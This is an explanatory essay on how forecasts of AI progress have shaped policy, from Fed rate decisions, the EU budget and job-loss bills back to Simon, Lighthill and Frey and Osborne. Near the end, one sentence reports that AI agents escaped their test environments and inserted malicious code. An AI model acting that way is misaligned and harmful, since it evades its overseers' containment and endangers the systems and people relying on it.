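But AI investment is unlikely to be the main cause of American inflation. Warsh told the Jackson Hole audience that 54% of the goods and services in the Fed's preferred price index had risen by more than 3% in a year, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. Expensive chips don't explain increases across so much of the economy, even if electricity and builders' wages affect many other prices. Cook herself described AI demand as one more shock on top of the Iran war and tariffs.

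The Fed also has a case for ignoring some of these price increases. When phones cost more, buyers have less to spend on other things, so higher phone prices need not cause lasting inflation unless total spending also grows. Warsh said he wants to measure the underlying trend, without the quirks of particular prices. But if AI investment and share prices are also raising total spending, as Musalem believes, the Fed has a reason to respond even if it ignores phone prices.

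### From the op-ed to a rate increase

Kedia (2026) warned in May, in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*, that Warsh's belief in AI as a guaranteed disinflationary force could lead to premature rate cuts. By then Warsh had already become more careful. At his Senate confirmation hearing, he said that the Fed needed better data first and should resist betting policy on gains that might not materialise (Asianet Newsable). He also told senators that the Fed must update its models for AI and that "we don't have a long time to do new studies" (MeriTalk).

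He took office in May 2026. In July the committee agreed unanimously that inflation was too high, but most members, including Warsh, preferred to wait for more information before changing rates.

At Jackson Hole on 28 August, Warsh said that AI was progressing faster than even its evangelists had predicted, and that it might be a new factor of production, alongside labour and capital. He made no forecast of its economic effects, asking instead whether AI would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, "And if so, when?" He had set up a task force to study such questions, but said its recommendations would have "no bearing" on current decisions about interest rates. For those decisions, the Fed had to be confident that underlying inflation was moving towards 2%, "clearly and at sufficient speed".

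On 16 September the committee raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision* (Rogers, 2026) reports that the vote was 12–0 and that the increase was the first in three years. In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (Warsh, 2026), Warsh called productivity growth "strong" but justified the increase by inflation, which he put at about 3.6% for August. Higher productivity had been the reason to expect lower rates in the op-ed, but by September it was plainly not lowering inflation enough to satisfy him.

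This is weak evidence against the long-run forecast. The war with Iran was pushing up prices, as CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) reports, and inflation might have been higher still without the productivity gains. The forecast and the September increase could both prove right if AI transforms output in 2029, since a rate decision mostly affects the next year or two. Nobody can score the phrase "significant disinflationary force" either, because it has no number or date.

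The episode is better evidence about when to act on such a forecast. If the Fed had cut rates in the spring because it expected a boom, it would have stimulated spending while inflation was well above target. Inflation then accelerated in October, so the Fed would probably have had to raise rates by more to make up for the cut. Waiting risked a smaller mistake. If AI was about to bring inflation down, the September increase left rates a quarter point too high, and the committee could undo it within a few meetings. Governments can rarely revise pensions or tax law that quickly. The case for waiting would be weaker with inflation at 2% and unemployment rising.

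Warsh's tone changed again in mid-October, when he warned of an AI "shock" at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and promised to contain inflation. He thought AI would eventually create wealth, though the path might be "very bumpy", according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). The committee left its rate at 3.75% to 4% that month.

On 16 November he opened a conference of the task force on productivity and jobs, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen helps to lead. Productivity growth had been reasonably strong, Warsh said, but had not "yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside". Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) gives the three possibilities he described:

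- AI raises productivity, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and the country stays close to full employment while growth remains above its long-run average.
- Growth is just as persistent, but AI displaces workers faster than they find new jobs, and unemployment rises.
- AI disappoints investors, share prices fall and the economy slows. It recovers in time, without the productivity gains.

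Fed staff had started to build scenarios of this kind with simple models. Warsh called them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts", and *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him adding that the most accurate outcome was probably not among them. He did not say what each scenario would mean for interest rates, but the arguments above suggest that the shared boom would probably raise the neutral rate. Mass displacement would leave the Fed with a harder choice, because lower rates can support spending but can't retrain displaced workers. The case for cutting rates is clearest if AI disappoints, which is nearly the reverse of what Warsh argued in 2025.

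The speech also left out inflation, although many of his colleagues were blaming the data-centre boom for it and calling for another rate increase. Investors expected one at the meeting on 8 and 9 December. EconoTimes' *Markets Retain Next Week's Fed Hike Bets as 2027 Expectations Ease* (2026) put the probability implied by market prices at 90.9%, and Once (2026), in *Fed rate hike all but certain*, reported that markets had priced in a quarter-point increase, which would raise the range to 4–4.25%. Brooks (2026), in *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?*, expected Warsh to sound firm about inflation as well, though investors had reduced their bets on further increases in 2027.

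## Company leaders' predictions in spending plans and labour policy

The Fed can wait for better data and act at its next meeting, but the European Union plans its budget seven years at a time. Officials negotiated the 2021 to 2027 budget before ChatGPT existed. On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), cited AI progress as a reason to make the next budget easier to change. During the last negotiations, she said in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

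### A date in the EU budget speech

The current EU budget allocates 90% of its money in advance, and officials could redirect less than 4%. Von der Leyen called this share far too small, because nobody knows what the EU will face next. She gave AI as one example, but the case for a flexible budget does not depend on it. She also named storms, floods, heatwaves, new trade rules and geopolitical tension, and the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had already forced the Commission to improvise.

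It would even stand if the new date were wrong. When an expected date moves 24 years within about five, that is a good reason not to tie a seven-year plan to any date, and a later move back to 2040 would have made the same point. (The forecast matters more for another proposal in the speech, a fund for strategic industries that include AI, space, biotechnology and defence. How much of that money AI should get does depend on what AI will be able to do.)

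The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request asking where the date came from. Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually supplied statements by three company heads: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on.

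On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The scientists called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (quoted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*) and asked von der Leyen to retract her statement and seek impartial scientific evidence. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) by Shrishak and Birhane, who both signed it.

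A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios".

The spokesperson's reply is partly fair, because to "approach" human reasoning is less than to reach it, and MLex's summary of the dispute does not make that distinction clear. But von der Leyen had named a year, said "we expect", and offered no other scenario for AI. The spokesperson's version was the better argument, and von der Leyen could have used it in May without weakening her case for flexibility.

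### The same claim in 2025 and in 2026

The executives' best-known public statements were more cautious than the speech. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2024, Huang guessed that AI would do well on every human test within five years, or by 2029. The Commission's expectation in the speech, "next year", was the early end of the most optimistic range.

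Better evidence was available. METR's March 2025 paper on time horizons found that a leading model could complete, half the time, tasks that take people a little under an hour, and that this length had doubled about every seven months. Three more doublings would bring it to nearly seven hours by the end of 2026. An official could therefore have defended the narrower claim that, if the trend held, AI would soon do most of a day's programming at a stretch. A large 2023 survey pointed to a later date, with AI researchers putting an even chance on machines beating people at every task by 2047. That is a harder standard than approaching human reasoning, but the date is close to the one von der Leyen treated as obsolete. The International AI Safety Report, written by experts with EU backing and published in January 2025, described disagreement over whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely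 rapid.

On that evidence, there was a serious possibility that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, and in mathematics and programming this was perhaps likely. The Commission had no good basis for saying it expected this in reasoning generally, and three people who sell AI or its chips were a poor choice of sources.

By late 2026, von der Leyen's claim that AI would "approach human reasoning" looks close to right. AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and can do a week's software work in half of its attempts, though it still makes mistakes on easy questions about pictures and on work that requires judgement. For mathematics, the claim understates what AI can do. Nobody can score the claim exactly, because von der Leyen never said what would count as approaching human reasoning.

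The scientists' record is mixed too. They were right about the sourcing, but they also stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*. METR's data already gave such predictions some support, and in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Contest problems are only a small part of human reasoning, but if the scientists discounted the results for that reason, they also needed to specify what evidence would change their minds.

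Even if the claim turned out well, its poor support matters for the next decision. If progress had stalled in the summer of 2025, the three executives would probably have made much the same statements beforehand, and von der Leyen would have given the same speech.

Shrishak and Birhane argue that this habit already costs money. They cite the Commission's AI Continent plan, in which officials expect the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The costs they list include the Commission's own AI tool for staff, at about €7 million over three years. That example is weak, because whether such a tool is worth buying depends on what it can do today. Their stronger example is the EU's aim to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and a country that builds for AGI could end up with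 power lines and buildings it doesn't need, though demand for existing AI might use the extra capacity.

A summit on the EU budget in late November 2026 ended without agreement, as Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reports. Leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026). The year von der Leyen named may end before the EU has a budget for 2028.

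### Amodei's unemployment forecast

Eight days after the speech, Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He gave no probability for either outcome.

Amodei's two predictions, that half of entry-level office jobs could go and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%, are consistent only at the low end of that range. The American labour force is about 170 million people, and in June 2026 unemployment was 4.2%, or about 7 million people. A rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work, which is conceivable if there are 20 million entry-level office jobs and half of them go. A rate of 20% would mean 27 million more. If those losses were half of all entry-level office jobs, there would have to be 54 million such jobs,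 about a third of all employment. Unemployment of 20% would therefore require layoffs far beyond entry-level office workers, or a deep recession as well.

According to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025), Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, cited the executive's warning as an impetus for their *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). They introduced the bill on 5 November 2025, and it went to committee. In the statement that Fox News quotes, Hawley attributed the 10–20% figure to what "experts project", without mentioning that it came from one executive with an interest in the matter.

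The case for the bill depends little on the forecast. Companies and federal agencies would report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and the Labor Department would publish the results. Sara Jacobs, who is co-leading the House version, argued for it on the grounds that "we don't yet know when, how, or to what extent" AI will change work, in a statement from the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford. The bill's practical weakness is that the reports may be inaccurate. A bank that cuts 500 jobs after a bad year, in the same month that it installs an AI system, may not know how many of the cuts to attribute to AI, and it may prefer an answer that pleases shareholders.

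Other proposals in Congress would also mainly gather more information. Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper want to add questions about AI to federal surveys (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Another bill would create a commission to project AI's effects within seven months and recommend laws within thirteen, according to MeriTalk.

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by Bernie Sanders's Democratic minority staff on the Senate's labour committee (HELP), used the forecast to argue for a much larger programme. It paired the forecast with an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, including 89% of fast-food and counter jobs. The staff produced the estimate by asking ChatGPT to go through federal job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. They acknowledged that no one knows exactly what will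 happen.

The ChatGPT estimate adds very little to Amodei's because the two are not independent. Chatbots learn from public text, which includes many predictions by executives. The estimate also treats tasks as if they were jobs. In Senate testimony in 2026, the economist Liya Palagashvili warned against equating the automation of tasks with job loss, though she found some cause for concern about young people entering exposed occupations.

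Amodei has suggested remedies of his own. How much each proposal depends on mass unemployment varies a good deal:

| Proposal | What it would do | If AI causes few job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly job reports (Hawley and Warner) | Make employers disclose AI-related layoffs, hiring and retraining | The reports help to show it, for the price of some paperwork |
| Robot tax (Sanders's staff) | Tax large corporations to help workers harmed by AI | It discourages useful automation, with little harm to repair |
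| Token tax (Amodei, 2025) | Take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models | It still raises money, but there is less need to redistribute it |
| Wage insurance (Amodei, 2026) | Top up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one | It costs little, because few people claim |
| Universal basic income (Amodei, 2026) | Pay everyone a regular sum | It costs as much as it would in a crisis: about $3 trillion a year at $1,000 a month per adult |

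Sanders's staff also want a 32-hour week, paid leave and company pensions. They defend these partly with figures on wages and profits since 1973, so their case would still hold if AI made little progress for a decade. The robot tax would be harder to defend in that situation.

Axios adds that the token tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as Amodei expects. At 3%, raising $1 trillion in a year would take $33 trillion of AI revenue, which is more than the American economy produced in 2025. Raising $1 trillion over ten years would take an average of $3.3 trillion of AI revenue a year. A government that planned to pay for a basic income with this tax would be relying on the most extreme economic forecast.

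### Britain's twentyfold computing target

In January 2025 the British government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which it had commissioned from Matt Clifford, a technology investor. Ministers adopted his recommendation to expand the country's AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and start-ups, at least twentyfold by 2030.

Clifford's forecast was mainly about computing and gave no date for AGI. Developers had trained the leading models of 2024 with about 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and he thought similar growth likely by 2029. If progress continued at that rate, he expected AI to be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by then, and he said Britain would have to "run to stand still".

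Britain's target of expanding its public computing supply 20 times doesn't follow from the forecast that training the leading models will take 10,000 times more computing. If both came true, the supply would shrink to one five-hundredth of its starting size relative to what those models need. A target meant to let British academics train rivals to the leading models would have been far higher. The twentyfold target makes better sense as what the country might afford, because chips keep getting cheaper for the same work. If a pound buys 35% more computing each year, it buys about 4.5 times as much after five years, so 20 times the capacity costs only about 4.5 times the money.

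Britain could easily justify a smaller expansion without a forecast of AI progress. A government review in 2023 had already found that the country had 1.3% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and its scientists need computers for drug research and climate models as well as for AI. The forecast affects how much to buy and how soon. If researchers' needs grew only fivefold by 2030, three quarters of the enlarged system would stand idle. Chips lose most of their value within a few years, so buying in stages would limit the potential loss.

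(Forecasts were not the only influence in any case. In August 2024 the same government had shelved £500 million for the AI Research Resource, on the grounds that its predecessors had never budgeted for it. AI had not changed enough in five months to explain the reversal.)

Ministers also cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if Britain fully embraced it. The government valued this at up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. The 1.5-point figure is fifteen times the CBO's allowance for the United States, and the IMF does not sell AI. However, the figure was an upper limit that depended on adoption, and buying supercomputers does little to guarantee adoption.

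### What the sellers know

Company heads profit from high expectations of AI, because they need investors to pay for data centres years before the revenue arrives and customers to sign contracts. Huang's interest is the most direct in the British case, because a government with a computing target has to buy chips, which his company sells. Amodei's interest is mixed, because a warning that AI can replace half of an employer's junior staff may make the employer want to buy it, but also invites taxes and frightens the public. When Axios put the charge of hype to him, he said that sceptics should ask, "Well, what if they're right?" That possibility is a reason to prepare, but it isn't evidence that unemployment will reach 10% or 20%.

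Executives' forecasts can be sincere and still unrepresentative of informed opinion, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to found AI companies. Three executives' forecasts also shouldn't be counted as three independent opinions, since the executives read the same results and Amodei used to work for Altman.

The leaders of AI companies do know things that outsiders don't. They see models months before release and know how much computing power the next ones will get. Ignoring them altogether would mean losing some of the best information about the coming year.

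The weight officials should give a company leader's prediction depends on how often the leader would make it even if it were false. Suppose an official gives a 20% chance to some ability arriving next year. If it is coming, a company head will predict it 90% of the time. If it isn't, he will still predict it 60% of the time, out of optimism or because he is raising money. His prediction should then raise the official's estimate only to 27%. A prediction from an independent tester who is just as likely to predict a real advance, but raises a false alarm only 20% of the time, would raise it to 53%. Inside knowledge makes the executive's prediction more informative to the extent that it lowers his 60% false-alarm rate. It can do that for a model already in training, but not for the models of 2030, which nobody has seen.

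Inside information helps even less in predicting jobs, because a laboratory's results don't show how fast law firms will reorganise. Anthropic is an unusually good test, since two people with access to its internal information have disagreed in public. In July 2026 its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market and didn't expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, although hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened.

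Amodei's view of how AI will affect jobs has moved back and forth. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. Employment would hold up in that case only if customers wanted ten times as much of the product. A month later he argued that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. The models improved steadily throughout, so knowing more about them was evidently not enough to predict what would happen to jobs. His unemployment forecast has until May 2030 to come true, but so far it has done much worse than the prediction about reasoning.

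The critics also have interests, though smaller ones. The ICCL campaigns on technology policy, and an academic who has long argued that language models cannot reason has a reputation to protect. The signatories came from fields such as psychology, ethics and sociology as well as computer science, and most outsiders could not see the laboratories' unreleased work. Officials should also ask whether the signatories would have written the same letter if the evidence had been stronger.

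Von der Leyen still relies on company heads' views of AI. In September 2026 she told the European Parliament that the chief executives of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down work on AI that improves itself. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her as saying, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." It also reports a campaigner's complaint that she had copied Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier" almost word for word. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) includes a plan to bring the main laboratories together to discuss the idea.

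AI executives who call for a slowdown are more believable than those who promise dramatic advances, because a slowdown would reduce their sales, though it may also protect the companies already in the lead. This time, however, von der Leyen cited not only the executives' opinions but also incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code. Outside investigators can check these incidents.

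## Earlier predictions and the policies that followed them, 1960 to 2020

Nobody can fully score Amodei's unemployment forecast before 2030, but the deadlines for many older predictions about thinking machines have passed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found AI research, gave a lecture he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints a passage in which Simon said the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the lecture.

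### Simon's twenty years

Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces it to a 1960 essay, though people usually date it to Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965). The forecast failed on either date, since computers in 1985 could run a payroll but could not hold a conversation or tidy a room.

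In the essay, though, Simon mainly predicted which jobs people would still have, and he expected plenty to remain because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine is ten times as fast as a person at bookkeeping and twice as fast at digging trenches, and a firm has too few machines for both. The firm gains more by using its machines for bookkeeping, so people keep digging even though machines dig faster.

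Simon expected people to keep providing face-to-face services, solving problems that nobody could reduce to a routine, and working on rough ground, for example by driving earth-moving equipment. He also expected them to do less of an organisation's daily work and spend more time maintaining the system that did it. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) finds that these predictions "hold up remarkably well", unlike Simon's predictions about AI.

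The jobs forecast survived because it needed much less from the machines. Computers had to take over well-defined, repetitive tasks, and they did. (Langlois made his judgement in 2002. Comparative advantage gives people less protection if machines become so cheap that firms no longer have to ration them.)

### The commission that expected no sharp break

In the early 1960s, American politicians worried about automation because unemployment had stayed high since the Korean War. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public. In August 1964, with unemployment around 5%, President Johnson signed a law creating a national commission on automation (Conversable Economist, 2014). An article in *The New York Review of Books* described the commission's job as being to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

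Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation that involved computers, because his company sold them. (By that standard, von der Leyen could not have used any of her three sources on AI.)

In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected the idea that the country would soon produce so much, with so few workers, that paid employment would become obsolete. It first examined output per hour, which had grown about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and 3.2% a year since 1947, or 2.5% excluding farming. The increase was substantial, but the commission did not consider it revolutionary.

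They then looked at how long inventions took to affect the economy. Studies of past innovations suggested that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use, and perhaps another five to have a large economic effect. Any technology that would change the economy by 1976 therefore had to be on sale already, or close to it, in 1966. The members saw no such technology that would cause a sharp break, so they predicted no sharp break within ten years. CBO's allowance of 0.1 point is the same type of forecast, because it rests on AI applications already in production. Such forecasts work well as long as inventions keep taking many years to affect the economy.

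The commission blamed unemployment on weak spending. When productivity and the labour force both grow, output has to grow by roughly the sum of the two rates, less any fall in working hours, or unemployment will rise. Output grew only 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points a year would have stopped the rise in unemployment. The members wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". The effects of tax cuts had already begun to support their case, and the unemployment rate was 3.8% when they reported in February 1966.

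The commission's recommendations were bolder than its forecast. It proposed spending $2 billion on about 500,000 public service jobs, guaranteeing a minimum family income and studying a negative income tax, which pays money to people whose earnings fall below a threshold. It justified these proposals by the poverty and long-term unemployment of 1966, so they did not depend on predictions about computers. Reuther and four other members still complained that the report lacked urgency. Pressure on Congress eased as unemployment fell, and it did not fund public jobs on a similar scale until the 1970s, after recessions.

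The commission's predictions were fairly accurate. It published a government projection of 88.7 million jobs in 1975, and the actual figure was about 86 million, an error of 3% over eleven years. The projection assumed 3% unemployment, but an oil crisis and a deep recession had raised the rate to 8.5% by 1975. Productivity growth had also slowed by then, although people who feared automation had expected it to speed up.

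### Lighthill's verdict on British research

Britain's best-known official forecast about AI was pessimistic. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. He spent two months on it, and the council published his survey the next year with replies from researchers (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*).

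Lighthill approved of research on automating particular tasks and of computer models of the brain, but he condemned the general work between the two, which he called "Building Robots". His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a game allows 30 moves at each turn, a program looking four moves ahead must consider 810,000 sequences, and one looking six ahead must consider 729 million. A faster computer can therefore look only slightly further ahead. Programs did well only where researchers had supplied extensive human knowledge of the subject, and a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

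Lighthill thought it unrealistic to expect such a program in the twentieth century, and he was right. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that machines might match human intelligence in the 1980s and exceed it by 2000. But he also thought that recognising handwriting was completely out of reach, and by the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

The overview published with the Lighthill report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. It is hard to tell how much of this Lighthill caused, because many researchers already had doubts and he gave funders a reason to act on them. Not every country followed Britain. Another history describes 1975 to 1985 as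 boom years for AI, when government and industry funding held up overall.

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous knowledge of the field. Lighthill therefore had an independence that company heads lack, but he also lacked expertise. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, made the more important objection in his published reply. He argued that the general research had its own aim, which was to find the principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that the two kinds of work Lighthill approved of could hardly flourish without it.

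Lighthill's forecast was much more accurate than the enthusiasts', but it wasn't enough to decide whether to fund the research. A goal can be more than 25 years away and still be worth pursuing, particularly when the research is cheap. Sutherland's argument depended on how much later successes would rely on early general work, and a date for human-level AI is little help in estimating that.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

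Britain returned to AI in the 1980s largely because of a Japanese plan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would work out what a user wanted and then do it. The planners expected what they called "Knowledge Information Processing" to be the main use of computers in the next decade. Shapiro (1992), recalling a report he had written ten years earlier, says the project was also supposed to raise Japan's prestige and answer the criticism that the country only exploited other people's research.

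The planners also bet on machines that would use many processors at once and run logic programs, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer derives the answers. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

Other countries reacted to Japan's project long before it had results. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas, and the Defense Department began a programme to develop intelligent systems, including tanks that could steer themselves. That programme cost about $1 billion, more than twice what Japan spent. Britain started its own, the Alvey Programme, in 1984. The forecast that Japan would lead the world in computing thus helped competing projects get funding. Sarma and colleagues say that one limit of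 AI forecasting is that forecasts tend to influence what they predict.

Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces the New York Times report from June 1992, when the project was ending. According to the report, the project had missed many of its goals, Japan's computer companies did not want the technology, and the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The choice of technology had seemed wise in 1982, but the industry had since developed in a different direction.

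Evaluators who asked whether the research had succeeded judged the project more favorably. In a 1993 summary, Kahaner found that it had achieved its objectives. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, considered economic impact the wrong test for basic research, whose benefits might take many years and could prove enormous. He wrote that an economist would have to call the project a "total failure", with an economic impact probably close to zero.

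More than thirty years later, the Japanese project's approach looks half right. Bibel praised the project for showing how much computers gain from working in parallel, and today's AI runs on chips that perform thousands of calculations at once. But today's AI learns from data instead of following logical rules that programmers wrote, so it draws little on the Japanese machines.

As a sensible precaution, the ministry's planners divided the project into three stages and made the research budget depend on what each stage achieved, according to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*. Because the engineers built working machines, they could pass such a review even as demand for the machines disappeared. A check on whether customers still wanted this kind of computer might have caught the problem years earlier.

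### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Few forecasts of automation have travelled as far as the one by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They reached the figure in four steps:

1. They took 702 occupations from a federal database that describes the skills and tasks each one involves.
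2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand as automatable or not. The test was whether someone could specify the tasks well enough for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to do them, given enough data.
3. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labels. It used nine characteristics of each occupation that they thought made automation difficult, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation.
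4. The model then gave all 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne called anything above 70% high risk and added up the workers in those occupations.

The model could extend the experts' opinions to other occupations but could not correct them. When Frey and Osborne tested its accuracy, they measured how well it reproduced the experts' labels, because no occupation in the data had a known outcome.

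The estimate also covered only what machines could technically do. Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, which would have required assumptions about wages, regulation and the cost of the machines. Many readers took the 47% figure as a forecast of job losses anyway.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that 9% of American workers were at high risk, far fewer than in the Oxford study, which used the same 70% threshold. They objected that people with the same job title do different things. Bookkeeping clerks had a 98% risk in the Oxford study, yet only about a quarter of them said in an international survey that they worked without any teamwork or face-to-face contact. They used the survey to estimate how the Oxford scores varied with the tasks people reported, and then scored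 each worker separately.

Arntz and her colleagues started from the Oxford scores, so the gap between the two estimates doesn't reflect a more pessimistic view of the technology. Much of it comes from combining individual scores with a threshold. Suppose 100 clerks all get a score of 75% because of their job title. All 100 count as high risk. If half of them really have a risk of 55% and the other half 95%, the average is still 75%, but only 50 clerks are above the threshold. The task-based method is better because it uses more information, though neither figure shows how many people will lose their jobs.

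In 2015 Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, used the Oxford approach to suggest that up to 15 million British jobs could be at risk of automation. A White House report in December 2016 put the share of jobs at risk at 9% to 47% and recommended education, retraining and a stronger safety net. Those proposals made sense at either end of the range, although a programme for 9% of workers would look very different from one for 47%.

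American employment rose from about 136 million jobs in late 2013 to 152 million in February 2020, and unemployment fell from around 7% to 3.5%. This refutes the popular reading, at least for the first six years, but not a claim about what machines could do. The scores were more useful for comparing occupations. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD, in *What Happened to Jobs at High Risk of Automation?* (2021), studied 21 countries using later risk scores also derived from the Oxford labels. From 2012 to 2019, employment grew 6% in the riskiest occupations and 18% in the safest.

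Some of Frey and Osborne's capability scores now look too low. Their model gave mathematicians about a 5% chance of being automatable and application developers about 4%, compared with 94% for waiters, mostly because mathematics and software development demand originality. These are among the fields where AI has since advanced furthest.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

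Teaching hospitals ignored Hinton, and American programmes offered a record number of places for new radiologists in 2025, more than 1,200. The New York Times' *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, even though it used AI widely. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, but that he still thought he had been right about the direction of change.

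The ten-year version of his prediction about image analysis looks about right, given how well AI now reads scans. His advice failed because radiologists also perform procedures, decide which scan a patient needs and discuss findings with other doctors, and because the number of scans kept rising.

The advice would also have been unusually hard to reverse. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school. If programmes had stopped admitting people in 2017, no new radiologists would have finished training in 2022. Even if admissions had resumed that year, hospitals would have had to wait until 2027 for the next ones.

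### Which predictions people remember

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, reducing each to a single date. Experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as new ones.

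Expertise made little visible difference to the dates people chose. Experts and non-experts could not yet be compared on accuracy, because many of the dates still lay in the future. The predictions of I. J. Good, a British mathematician, show how expertise can make so little difference. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he named 1978, which was 16 years away, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, he pushed his predicted date back by about 15 years.

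The collection is a poor sample. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned about the dangers of AI, compiled it. Muehlhauser examined a version with 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three sources: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by one blogger in 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992, when most researchers had become cautious.

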